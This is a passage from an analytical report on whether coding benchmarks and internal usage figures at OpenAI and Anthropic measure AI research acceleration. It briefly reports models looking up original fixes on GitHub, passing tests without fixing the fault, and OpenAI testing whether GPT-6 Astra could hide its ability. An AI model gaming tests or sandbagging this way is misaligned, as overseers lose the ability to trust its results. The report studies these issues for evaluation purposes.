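In its 2025 study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each issue. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, excluding several in which it had found the original solution on GitHub. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's changes, four of which had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not work correctly.

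METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to make a passing change ready to merge, about a third of the time the whole job took. So a change that no maintainer would accept can still save an engineer time, though the estimate is rough and comes from people who did not write the original code.

METR (2026) then ran a larger study with four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

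The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which their projects had already merged, and accepted 68%. Some of the rejections reflect taste, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least four-fifths ready. Standards may also have changed since the projects merged them. METR treated 68% as the best achievable result and divided the models' acceptance rates by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

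Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by the automated one, and 35 points lower without the adjustment.

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons: the change did not solve the problem, it broke something else, or the code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Changes from newer Claude models were more often rejected only for poor code, whereas those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet often passed the tests without solving the problem. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

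METR does not conclude that models cannot write code that maintainers would accept. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. However, METR made the review more lenient in one respect by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests.

One result in the study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found faults in more than half of the problems it covered. The maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change for only one issue.

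Part of the difference is chance, since with only 27 issues, METR's result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The two studies also counted different things. OpenAI counted problems whose tests could reject good work, while METR counted changes that were good enough to merge but that the tests had actually rejected. A weak model that misunderstands the Pylint issue fails the unfair test, but it would also fail a fair one. As models improve, a larger share of their failures comes from faulty tests. These tests therefore distort the scores of the strongest models most, and those are the models whose safety ratings are hardest to decide.

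### Private code from startups

SWE-bench Pro includes 276 problems from the private code of 18 startups. Scale bought access to the code and publishes the scores but not the problems. This commercial set is closer to OpenAI's test than the public set is, because models are unlikely to have seen its code in training. The next table compares scores on both sets from runs in which Deng and colleagues limited the number of steps.

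| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Every model did worse on the commercial set, losing about a fifth to a half of its score. The margin of error for a single commercial score is up to about five points, so the drop for Claude Opus 4.1 could be partly chance. The fact that models from three companies all scored lower is better evidence that the commercial problems are harder.

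The comparison can't show why the private problems are harder. The models may have relied on memorized public code, or the startups' code may be more tangled and less well documented. Both explanations fit, since the problems differ as well as the code. For OpenAI's test, the explanation matters because if memorization inflated the public scores, the lower scores on private code would be the accurate ones, whereas if messy code caused the drop, its size would depend on how tidy each company's code is.

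Later comparisons of commercial and public scores can mislead if the tests ran under different limits. In September 2026, the software vendor Morph copied Scale's commercial leaderboard and put the public scores beside it. Claude Sonnet 4 is listed at 9.1% on the commercial set and 42.7% on the public one, a gap of almost 34 points. But its public score had been 17.6% under the tighter limits, so about 25 of those points probably come from the looser limits. They may also explain part of the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's scores of 23.4% and 45.9%.

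### Bugs from Google's own tracker

Google has published a much more detailed account of a test on its own code than OpenAI has. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (Rondon, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 178 bugs that Google engineers had fixed in the company's main repository, a monorepo like the one behind Monorepo-Bench. People had reported 78 of the bugs, and automated tools had reported the other 100, with instructions for reproducing the failure.

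The researchers first removed many bugs, keeping only those whose tests failed before the real fix and passed after it. They dropped tests that gave different results on different runs, and left out bugs with fixes of 150 lines or more or reports that relied on screenshots. They also excluded bugs whose tests demanded "magic constants", their term for names or values that nobody could work out from the report or the code. This rule would have excluded the earlier example, in which a log entry had to be called "grad_norm".

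Their agent, Passerine, had five commands, including one to search Google's code and one to run tests. It used Gemini 1.5 Pro and made 20 attempts at each bug. The researchers counted a bug as plausibly fixed if at least one attempt passed the tests. They then read the passing changes and counted a fix as valid only if it did the same thing as the engineer's.

| Who or what reported the bug | Bugs | Passed the tests | Valid fix |
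|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Tools that detect memory and timing errors | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| A tool that finds tests whose results depend on their order | 50 | 68% | 24% |

These figures are out of date as a guide to what AI can do, and they would have been lower with a single attempt per bug. The differences between the rows are more useful. For the order-dependent tests, the agent produced no valid fix for almost two-thirds of the bugs it seemed to fix. The check ran the tests in only one order, so a change could pass by making that order work without fixing the underlying fault. For bugs that people reported, 14 of the 20 apparent fixes were valid, which the researchers attribute to the strictness of the engineers' own tests.

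Much of the difficulty was finding the right place in the code. When Google's agent failed to fix a bug reported by a person, it had edited the correct file only 3.5% of the time, compared with 53.8% for bugs reported by automated tools. The reports from people contained fewer clues. Only 18% of a larger sample of Google's bug reports mentioned two or more likely names from the code, compared with about 60% in SWE-bench. If the hints in OpenAI's test named the right file, they removed the step where Google's agent most often went wrong.

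### Harder tests from production code

Two newer benchmarks suggest that models still have trouble with company code and reviewers' standards, even though they do very well on the revised SWE-bench Pro. Both benchmarks come from companies with a commercial interest in coding agents or private data, which is a reason for caution about how they chose the tasks.

*Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private code that Specific Labs licensed from companies. The tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system, and many involve several connected programs. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best result in September, 38.8%. It scored 99.1% on the second version of SWE-bench Pro.

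With ten tasks, one unusually hard or faulty task can move a score by ten points. The 640 scored attempts don't reduce this effect much, because they consist of eight attempts at each of the same ten tasks by each of eight combinations of model and scaffold. But chance in the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points. Either these tasks are much harder than the ones in SWE-bench Pro or their tests reject a lot of good work, and finding out which would take an audit like OpenAI's.

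Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is meant to measure what METR's maintainers judged, whether a change should be merged. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had open-source maintainers write the criteria for that decision. Each criterion has a weight, and a change that fails an essential one scores zero. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%.

Six leading models scored between 47% and 55% on the previous version of Cognition's test. On the new version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria, the same models scored between 24% and 45.5%. Models that had looked almost equal differed a lot on longer work. OpenAI's pull request test may have hidden similar differences in early 2026, when successive models scored about the same.

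### What carries over to a company's own test

Faulty tasks got into the public benchmarks despite careful human review. Three engineers checked every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but at least 16% were still faulty. Scale's staff rewrote and checked the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but about 30% were broken. OpenAI had to correct the grading of some of its pull request tasks early on, and some faulty ones probably remain.

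A company can find flawed problems in its own evaluation more easily than an outsider can. If a model records a value as "gradient_norm" and fails, someone at OpenAI can ask the engineer who wrote the original code whether the name matters, and then change either the prompt or the test. An outside auditor has to guess the answer from old discussions. The company can also run a rejected solution in the system it was meant for. These repairs take engineers away from other work, and some of those who wrote the code will have left or forgotten the details. OpenAI had the same advantages with OPQA and still reported scores for months on a set that included unsolvable problems.

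The audits also weaken the argument from o3's score of 44% in April 2025. Engineers found 34% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro broken. If the same share of the internal tasks had been impossible, o3 would have solved 67% of the rest, which is still low enough to support its rating. The same correction would raise a score of 60% to 91%, which would be too high to support that rating.

METR's results, by contrast, suggest that o3's 44% overstates how much of its work would have been accepted. If OpenAI's reviewers had rejected half of the changes that passed, the score would have fallen to about 22%. The drop was probably smaller for some of the code, because a researcher may accept untidy code for an experiment that will run once, while scikit-learn has a very large number of users and strict rules about style and documentation. For shared training code that many teams depend on, OpenAI's reviewers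 may be just as demanding as the maintainers.

The two corrections concern different things, so they do not simply cancel out. Faulty tests affect the measure of whether a model can write working code, while reviewers' standards affect how much work remains for a person. Both matter for OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns the help a model gives to researchers. A company could measure the effect of reviewers' standards directly by having its engineers review a mix of model-written and human-written changes without knowing which is which, as METR did. It could also let the model respond to the engineers' comments, as an assistant normally would, which METR's study did not allow.

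## What real use inside the companies shows

If a pull request test measures what OpenAI intended, a model with a higher score should get more done when engineers use it on live code. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on their staff's use of AI, which rose steeply in 2026, even in months when scores on Monorepo-Bench barely changed. It is much harder to tell how much this increase sped up research.

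### How much OpenAI's researchers use the models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it reported that researchers testing the model averaged more than twice as many output tokens per day as at their previous peak, with GPT-5.5. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Over six months, token use by agents inside the company had grown about 22-fold, and the share of research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold. OpenAI cautioned that these adoption figures do not by themselves measure research progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that pull requests and experiments per researcher also rose, but does not give amounts.

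In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, $600 buys up to 20 million tokens of output, far more than anyone could read in a day. According to Willison's (2026) description of the chart, the median was almost nothing in February, about $50 in April and about $150 in June, then climbed steeply from late July. Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

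By the same month, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. Until June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. A day of agent running time is not equivalent to a day of a person's work, though, because four agents that try the same fix and fail add as much to the count as four that succeed.

### What is left for people

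OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. A pull request test doesn't allow this kind of help, so it can understate what a model achieves when a person can correct it.

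Unlike scores on a fixed test, the success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over to the models. Researchers probably hand over harder tasks as the models improve, so a steady success rate could hide a real gain in ability. A rising rate might partly reflect researchers learning which tasks to keep for themselves.

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning was a very small share. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing, but technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew noticeably. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for getting technical support from other teams, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

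OpenAI published a second instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026) in November. By then, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the software that runs finished models. Because success rates vary so much between tasks, an average score depends heavily on the mix. A pull request test made up mostly of small repairs would predict little about work on inference code.

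Last summer, a researcher asked GPT-5.6 Sol, in a short prompt, to post-train Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Post-training is the stage in which developers teach a model particular skills and behavior after its initial training. Sol had to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the run and check that it worked, a job that a test built from pull requests would not include. OpenAI employee Jason Liu later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that adapting them would have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks. By that estimate, Sol saved about four weeks of skilled work.

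OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that Sol rewrote kernels that OpenAI uses to serve its customers, and that this and related kernel work cut the cost of running the models by 20%. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small helper model that drafts text for the main model to check, which made text generation more than 15% more efficient. These figures are more informative than a count of pull requests because they measure what the changes achieved. However, OpenAI does not estimate how much its engineers would have saved in the same time without Sol, and a company naturally picks its successes for such an article.

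### Anthropic's code and its staff surveys

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

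Counting pull requests would also be misleading because engineers can split up their work when changes take little effort to make. If someone divides an 800-line change into eight parts, it counts as eight pull requests instead of one, but the software is the same. Agents can also produce very large changes. In one OpenAI project, summarised by daily.dev, agents wrote about a million lines in 1,500 pull requests, an average of nearly 670 lines each. Epoch AI tried to get around the problem by having three AI models estimate how many hours a person would have needed for each of 7,524 pull requests. These estimates correct for size, but they measure effort rather than value. The models also assessed each pull request separately, so the same code could be counted more than once. Epoch AI removed six pull requests for that reason.

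Some of Anthropic's extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because the company would probably never have assigned anyone to make them.

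Anthropic has also asked its staff how much the models help. The questions and the groups changed from one survey to the next:

| Date | Model | Who answered | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude models then in use | 132 engineers and researchers | Claude used in 60% of work, productivity up 50% |
| September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | 7 researchers | None thought it could fully automate a junior researcher's work |
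| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | Median: 2 times as productive |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Staff | Median: 2 times, with answers from 1.3 to 8 |
| March 2026 | Mythos Preview | 130 members of research teams | Median: about 4 times as much output |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 18 staff | 4 thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on its scaffold |

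The first row comes from a study in which Anthropic also analysed records of Claude's use. Anthropic interviewed 53 people and found that 27% of the work done with Claude would not have happened otherwise, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*.

The answers about junior researchers are the most relevant to the purpose of a pull request test, but there are few of them. METR (2026), which cites the four out of 18, calls such results useful but hard to turn into a measure of acceleration. The change from none of seven to four of 18 is also weak evidence that views shifted. If 22% of staff had held the favourable view all along, a sample of seven would still have included none of them about 17% of the time. The later question was also easier to answer yes to, because it allowed for three months of improvements to the scaffold.

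The March poll asked respondents to compare working with AI to working with no AI at all, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Nobody had recently worked without AI, so they had to imagine it. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat below four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* recommends surveying staff who understand exactly what each measure of productivity means, ideally with an outside group asking the questions.

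Survey results also depend on who answers. The Opus 4.5 result came from heavy users, who presumably use the model often because it helps them. Hjalmar Wijk suspected that their answers were inflated, in comments that wunan reposted on the forum LessWrong. In a METR survey of technology workers, heavy users of coding agents reported larger gains than others, while METR's own employees, who knew the research on overestimation, reported smaller gains in value, according to Clawdbytes (2026).

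An individual's output is also different from a company's progress. In February 2026, the median answer in the Opus 4.6 survey was that individual output had doubled, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the overall speed-up from coding models at 15% to 20%.

### How much direction people still supply

Anthropic's June article considers what would follow if Claude never learned to choose good research problems. It supposes that people would spend most of their time on "the single-digit fraction of work that is ..." while Claude handled the rest. The Decoder reported that people are responsible for only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, which is nearly the opposite. Anthropic does not present its single-digit figure as a measurement.

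Anthropic ran a narrower test on 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude only what came before the detour and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%, but Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, but these results give little reason to let it choose the research direction by itself.

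Review has become a bottleneck too, which a pull request test could not have predicted because it ends before review begins. Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can read it, so an automated reviewer first checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Many Anthropic staff, though not all, think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

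### METR's trials with experienced developers

Neither company's figures include a comparison group of people doing similar work without AI. METR has run two trials that do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models.

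The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% range 2% to 39%), but the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. Becker and colleagues tested experts on code they knew very well, where a model can help least, so the slowdown may not apply to other programmers. The developers' misjudgment is more worrying for the staff surveys, because Anthropic's respondents were also estimating their own speed.

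The trial also shows that a test score can be a poor guide to usefulness. At about the same time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts at METR's open-source issues, and o3 solved 44% of OpenAI's pull request tasks. Models that could do a good share of such tasks alone were slowing down experts who used AI as an assistant. Those experts had to spend time writing prompts, waiting for answers, and checking and repairing them, which a test score does not measure.

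METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more), and both ranges include no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The data therefore left out the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say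 how long any single task had taken.

The developers' reluctance is evidence that they had come to value the tools, but the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down. Their reluctance also means there is no good randomised estimate for the agents of late 2026, which are far more capable than the tools in either trial. A company could partly avoid this problem by giving a new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the others and comparing what the teams achieved.

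### From more code to more research

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code implies for research. Kwa's simplest model treats a researcher's output as a product of two inputs:

output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

The exponents are based on a guess that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

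This is more than the twofold limit that applies if researchers must do a fixed amount of other work for each piece of code. In Kwa's model, extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher might build and try ten designs instead of thinking hard about which is best. Kwa argues that the eightfold rise supports this assumption, because if other work had strictly limited researchers, they would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code.

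That argument works only if the extra code is worth about as much as the old code. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and the gain in research output is roughly 1.8 to 2.1 times under a more detailed version of the model. Researchers may also be building tools they barely need, or coding more because it has become fun. Kwa's best guess after these corrections is about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with the analysis.

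Research also needs computing power, which coding agents don't supply. Kwa cites one formula by which a 2.8-fold gain in researchers' output would make a company's research only about 1.8 times as fast. This could explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that its overall rate of progress was still well short of doubling.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks instead at how fast the models improved. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models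 lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI adds about 0.7 times the old rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The estimate could therefore miss slow progress on less clearly defined problems, and pull request tests have the same limitation.

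The estimates for Anthropic get smaller as they get closer to measuring research progress. The company produces eight times as many lines of code, but its staff estimate that their output is four times as high, and Kwa estimates about 2.5 times. Its models improve about twice as fast, partly for reasons other than AI. The estimates cover slightly different months, but one would expect this order if much of the extra activity adds little.

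OpenAI's figures show a similar gap. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) reads the November charts as showing that use of coding tools had risen about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor were up about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that this is evidence against METR's estimate, because OpenAI's models are nearly as good as Anthropic's and should have produced a similar acceleration. The objection has some merit, but the number of experiments is a poor measure of progress. Computing power limits how many a company can run, and researchers with better tools might run the same number of larger or better-chosen ones.

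### Why use rose while scores stayed flat

From February to April 2026, OpenAI's new models scored about the same as their predecessors on Monorepo-Bench, or slightly higher. Over the same months, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from almost nothing to about $50 worth, then tripled by June. Faulty tasks may have hidden some improvement in the models, but even if every task had been sound, several other explanations could account for use rising so much while scores barely changed.

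A small gain in reliability can have a large effect on use. Suppose an engineer saves an hour whenever a model completes a task, but always spends half an hour describing the task and checking the result. She loses an average of three minutes per task if the model succeeds 45% of the time, and gains three if it succeeds 55% of the time. That ten-point improvement could take her from avoiding the model to using it all day.

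Use can also grow without any change in the models. OpenAI devoted a far larger share of its research computing power to coding agents, and researchers learned to run several at once. Once an agent can work unattended for hours, it uses many more tokens per request. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures the growth at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so a switch to a more expensive model would also count as more use. OpenAI's researchers do not pay those prices, so they have less reason than a customer to stop when the results aren't worth the cost.

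Some of the new use was also for work that Monorepo-Bench did not cover, such as watching training runs and answering technical questions. The tests that replaced it cover more of this work, and their scores rose along with use. GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% on the combined index of OpenAI's new research tests and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, and researchers' token output more than doubled between the two. The two increases could easily have coincided by chance, because there are so few models to compare and almost every measure of AI at OpenAI went up that summer.

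## Why outsiders cannot check the scores

Nobody outside OpenAI can run Monorepo-Bench or read its tasks. Such secrecy is normal, since a model might otherwise learn the answers in training. But OpenAI also leaves out facts that would reveal no code, such as the number of tasks and the score that would suggest a model had reached High, so even readers who trust its arithmetic can't tell how much a score means.

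### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives only the three steps of a Monorepo-Bench rollout, the rule for success, one chart and a sentence comparing GPT-5.5 with earlier models. OpenAI gives much more detail about some of its other tests, such as one it described in September 2026 in which models troubleshoot virology experiments. It has used both tests to help decide whether a model is High in the area of risk each test covers.

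| | Monorepo-Bench | Virology troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Not stated | 322 questions |
| Source of the tasks | A large internal repository, with no account of how OpenAI chose them | Virologists wrote and peer-reviewed the questions |
| Grading | Every hidden test must pass, but their number and content are not stated | The model must pick every true statement and no false one |
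| Human score | None | 36 experts averaged 22.1% |
| Score that would suggest High | Not stated | 31% |
| Model's score | Shown in a chart | 55.78% for GPT-6 Astra |

The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. Fifteen-minute repairs and week-long redesigns would both fit OpenAI's description of the tasks, but a score of 44% would mean something different in each case. The lack of a human score is a bigger gap, because OpenAI defines High by comparison with a mid-career engineer. OpenAI's staff completed all the original changes, but they knew the code and could ask colleagues what a change was for. An engineer given only the prompt might score 60% or 90%.

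OpenAI names the tools the model could use but not the scaffold, the time limit or the number of tokens allowed. Time and token limits can change a score a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on hacking tasks, and OpenAI reports that performance was still improving at that limit. If OpenAI stopped its own pull request attempts much earlier, the score may be well below what the model could do.

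OpenAI's policy calls for setting indicative thresholds in advance. If OpenAI also published them in advance, readers could check that it had not changed one after seeing a result. Readers know only that the threshold for the debugging test is above 78.05%, and they have no such lower bound for the pull request test.

### What chance could explain

The number of tasks determines how much of a difference between two scores could be luck. In April 2025, o3 solved 44% of the pull request tasks and o4-mini solved 39%. Suppose that each model made one attempt at each of *n* tasks, drawn at random and separately for each model from a large pool of similar ones. The usual 95% margin of error on the difference is then:

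1.96 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / *n* + 0.39 × 0.61 / *n*)

With 100 tasks per model, the margin of error is about 14 points, so a five-point lead could easily be luck. The margin shrinks to five points at roughly 750 tasks per model, but a test of that size would detect a true five-point gap only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the test would need about 1,500 tasks per model.

OpenAI presumably gave both models the same tasks, which makes the comparison less noisy. Only tasks that one model solves and the other fails add noise to the difference between their scores. If o3 alone solved 10% of the tasks and o4-mini alone solved 5%, about 230 tasks would be enough for a five-point margin.

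| Number of tasks | Margin with separate sets | Margin with the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 8 points |
| 250 | 9 points | 5 points |
| 750 | 5 points | 3 points |

Readers cannot use the smaller margins because OpenAI has not published how often the two models' results differed on the same task. Both columns also assume that the tasks are independent. If ten tasks depend on the same internal library, a model that uses the library incorrectly may fail all ten, and the ten results then provide little more information than one would.

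In September 2026, two months after dropping Monorepo-Bench from its capability tests, OpenAI used 50 of the benchmark's tasks to test whether GPT-6 Astra could hide its ability. (The chart's caption calls the test OAI-repoBench.) The full set may be much larger, but if it had only those 50 tasks, the uncertainty range around o3's 44% would be 31% to 58%.

Even the top of that range is well below what OpenAI's engineers achieved, so chance alone would not overturn the April 2025 rating. Chance matters more for the small differences of 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 did slightly better than other models. Those gains could have been luck, but it is equally possible that each model was several points better than the last and chance made the improvement look smaller.

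In the GPT-5.5 card, the UK AI Security Institute's results include margins of error, but OpenAI's sentence about Monorepo-Bench does not. GPT-5.5 solved 66.7% of expert-level hacking tasks on a single attempt, and GPT-5.4 solved 52.4%. The margins are 16 and 19 points, so readers can see that they shouldn't rely on the 14-point lead.

Astra's 78.05% on the debugging test is easier to analyse because OpenAI gives the number of bugs. The range around that score (63% to 88%) is too wide to tell whether the model is above or below a nearby threshold. But if there was no partial credit, and the bugs are independent and typical of a larger collection of bugs, the margin of error on the difference between Astra and GPT-5.5 is about 20 points. Astra led by more than 27 points, so even a test this small can confirm a big improvement.

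Readers can sometimes work out missing details from rounded scores. OpenAI gave scores of 8.33% and 5.8% on OPQA, its set of 20 problems based on major delays, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-5.5 scored 1.7%. OpenAI did not state the number of attempts per problem. If it was the same for every problem, the smallest number that fits all three scores is six, which gives 10, 7 and 2 successes out of 120 attempts.

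### Whether private code stays out of training

OpenAI's code is not on the internet, so a model can't have learned the pull request tasks from public web pages. But it could have learned them if OpenAI trained it on the company's code to make it more useful to staff, or on exercises built from the same pull requests that the test uses.

Test solutions could also enter a model's training data through records of staff sessions with AI. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to stop a training program from crashing on empty files. The agent's first attempt fails, she corrects it, and the team merges the result. The session record now contains the problem, a wrong answer and the right one. If OpenAI trained a model on that record and later turned the merged change into a test task, the solution would already be in the model's training data, even though nothing had leaked.

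For the Astra card, OpenAI simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, to look for misconduct. This shows that the company stores the sessions and can replay them, but not that it trains on them.

OpenAI's descriptions of its training data don't make clear whether the data includes its internal code. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI lists public information, data from partners, and information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That phrase most likely refers to examples written for training, but it could also cover internal code. In the Astra card, OpenAI shortened the description to "diverse datasets" and no longer listed the sources.

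The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found the same gap when it scored the company's disclosures about o3. OpenAI scored zero for disclosure of overlap between training data and capability tests, use of customers' data in training, and outside access to the training data. A zero means that OpenAI did not disclose the information, and is not evidence of contamination.

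OpenAI sometimes treats unpublished test material as if its models had never seen it. In the Astra card, it calls a set of 60 biology questions "uncontaminated" because it made them in-house with a partner and never published them. The model therefore couldn't have learned them from the internet, but readers still have to trust that OpenAI kept them out of its training data.

Contamination is the less dangerous kind of error for a safety rating because it raises scores. A model that fails most of the tasks despite having seen some of them is probably even weaker than it looks. The slow rise in scores after April 2025 is also weak evidence against heavy contamination. Contamination matters more for the test's last months, when OpenAI considered the test close to saturation, because models that had memorised past changes could have approached the maximum score without getting much better at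 new ones.

A model would have an unfair advantage if it had memorized a particular fix during training. General familiarity with OpenAI's libraries is acceptable, because the company's engineers have it too and it makes a model more useful to them. To check for memorized fixes, OpenAI could compare a model's score on changes merged before its training data ended with its score on later changes of similar difficulty. OpenAI used later material this way when it rebuilt ExploitBench, its test of attacks on known software flaws. For pull requests, it could publish both scores without showing any code.

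### The wrong model's verdict

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, it wrote in the system card that the self-improvement results ruled out a High rating "for GPT-5.4 Thinking", the previous model, although the results were for GPT-5.5.

A reader pointed this out in *GPT5.5 released*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, and guessed that OpenAI had copied the passage from the previous card and forgotten to change the name. The reader found this "a bit suspicious", partly because the card was so short. The reader also found it odd that a model with impressive results elsewhere had hardly improved on the self-improvement tests. It was, by their count, about the same on two, better on one and worse on one.

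Another reader soon replied that OpenAI had fixed the name, and the online card now gives the verdict for GPT-5.5. Comments in the thread suggest that OpenAI also replaced a faulty chart for Monorepo-Bench. OpenAI added a notice that it had updated the card on April 24. The full notice, which ConductAtlas reproduces on its page of changes, mentions only new information about safeguards for customers who build on the model, not the corrected verdict.

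The mistake was probably clerical, and there is no sign that OpenAI skipped the assessment. Mowshowitz, who quotes the corrected wording, agreed that GPT-5.5 was below High and thought the results were enough to rule out a sudden jump in ability.

Readers caught the error because anyone could see the wrong name, but they would have had little chance of catching a wrong score. In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a public test of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It recorded the correction in a dated change log, which is better practice than the April notice. An outside researcher could have found that error by running HealthBench, but only someone at OpenAI could find a similar one in Monorepo-Bench.

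### Reasons for secrecy and incentives to shade a score

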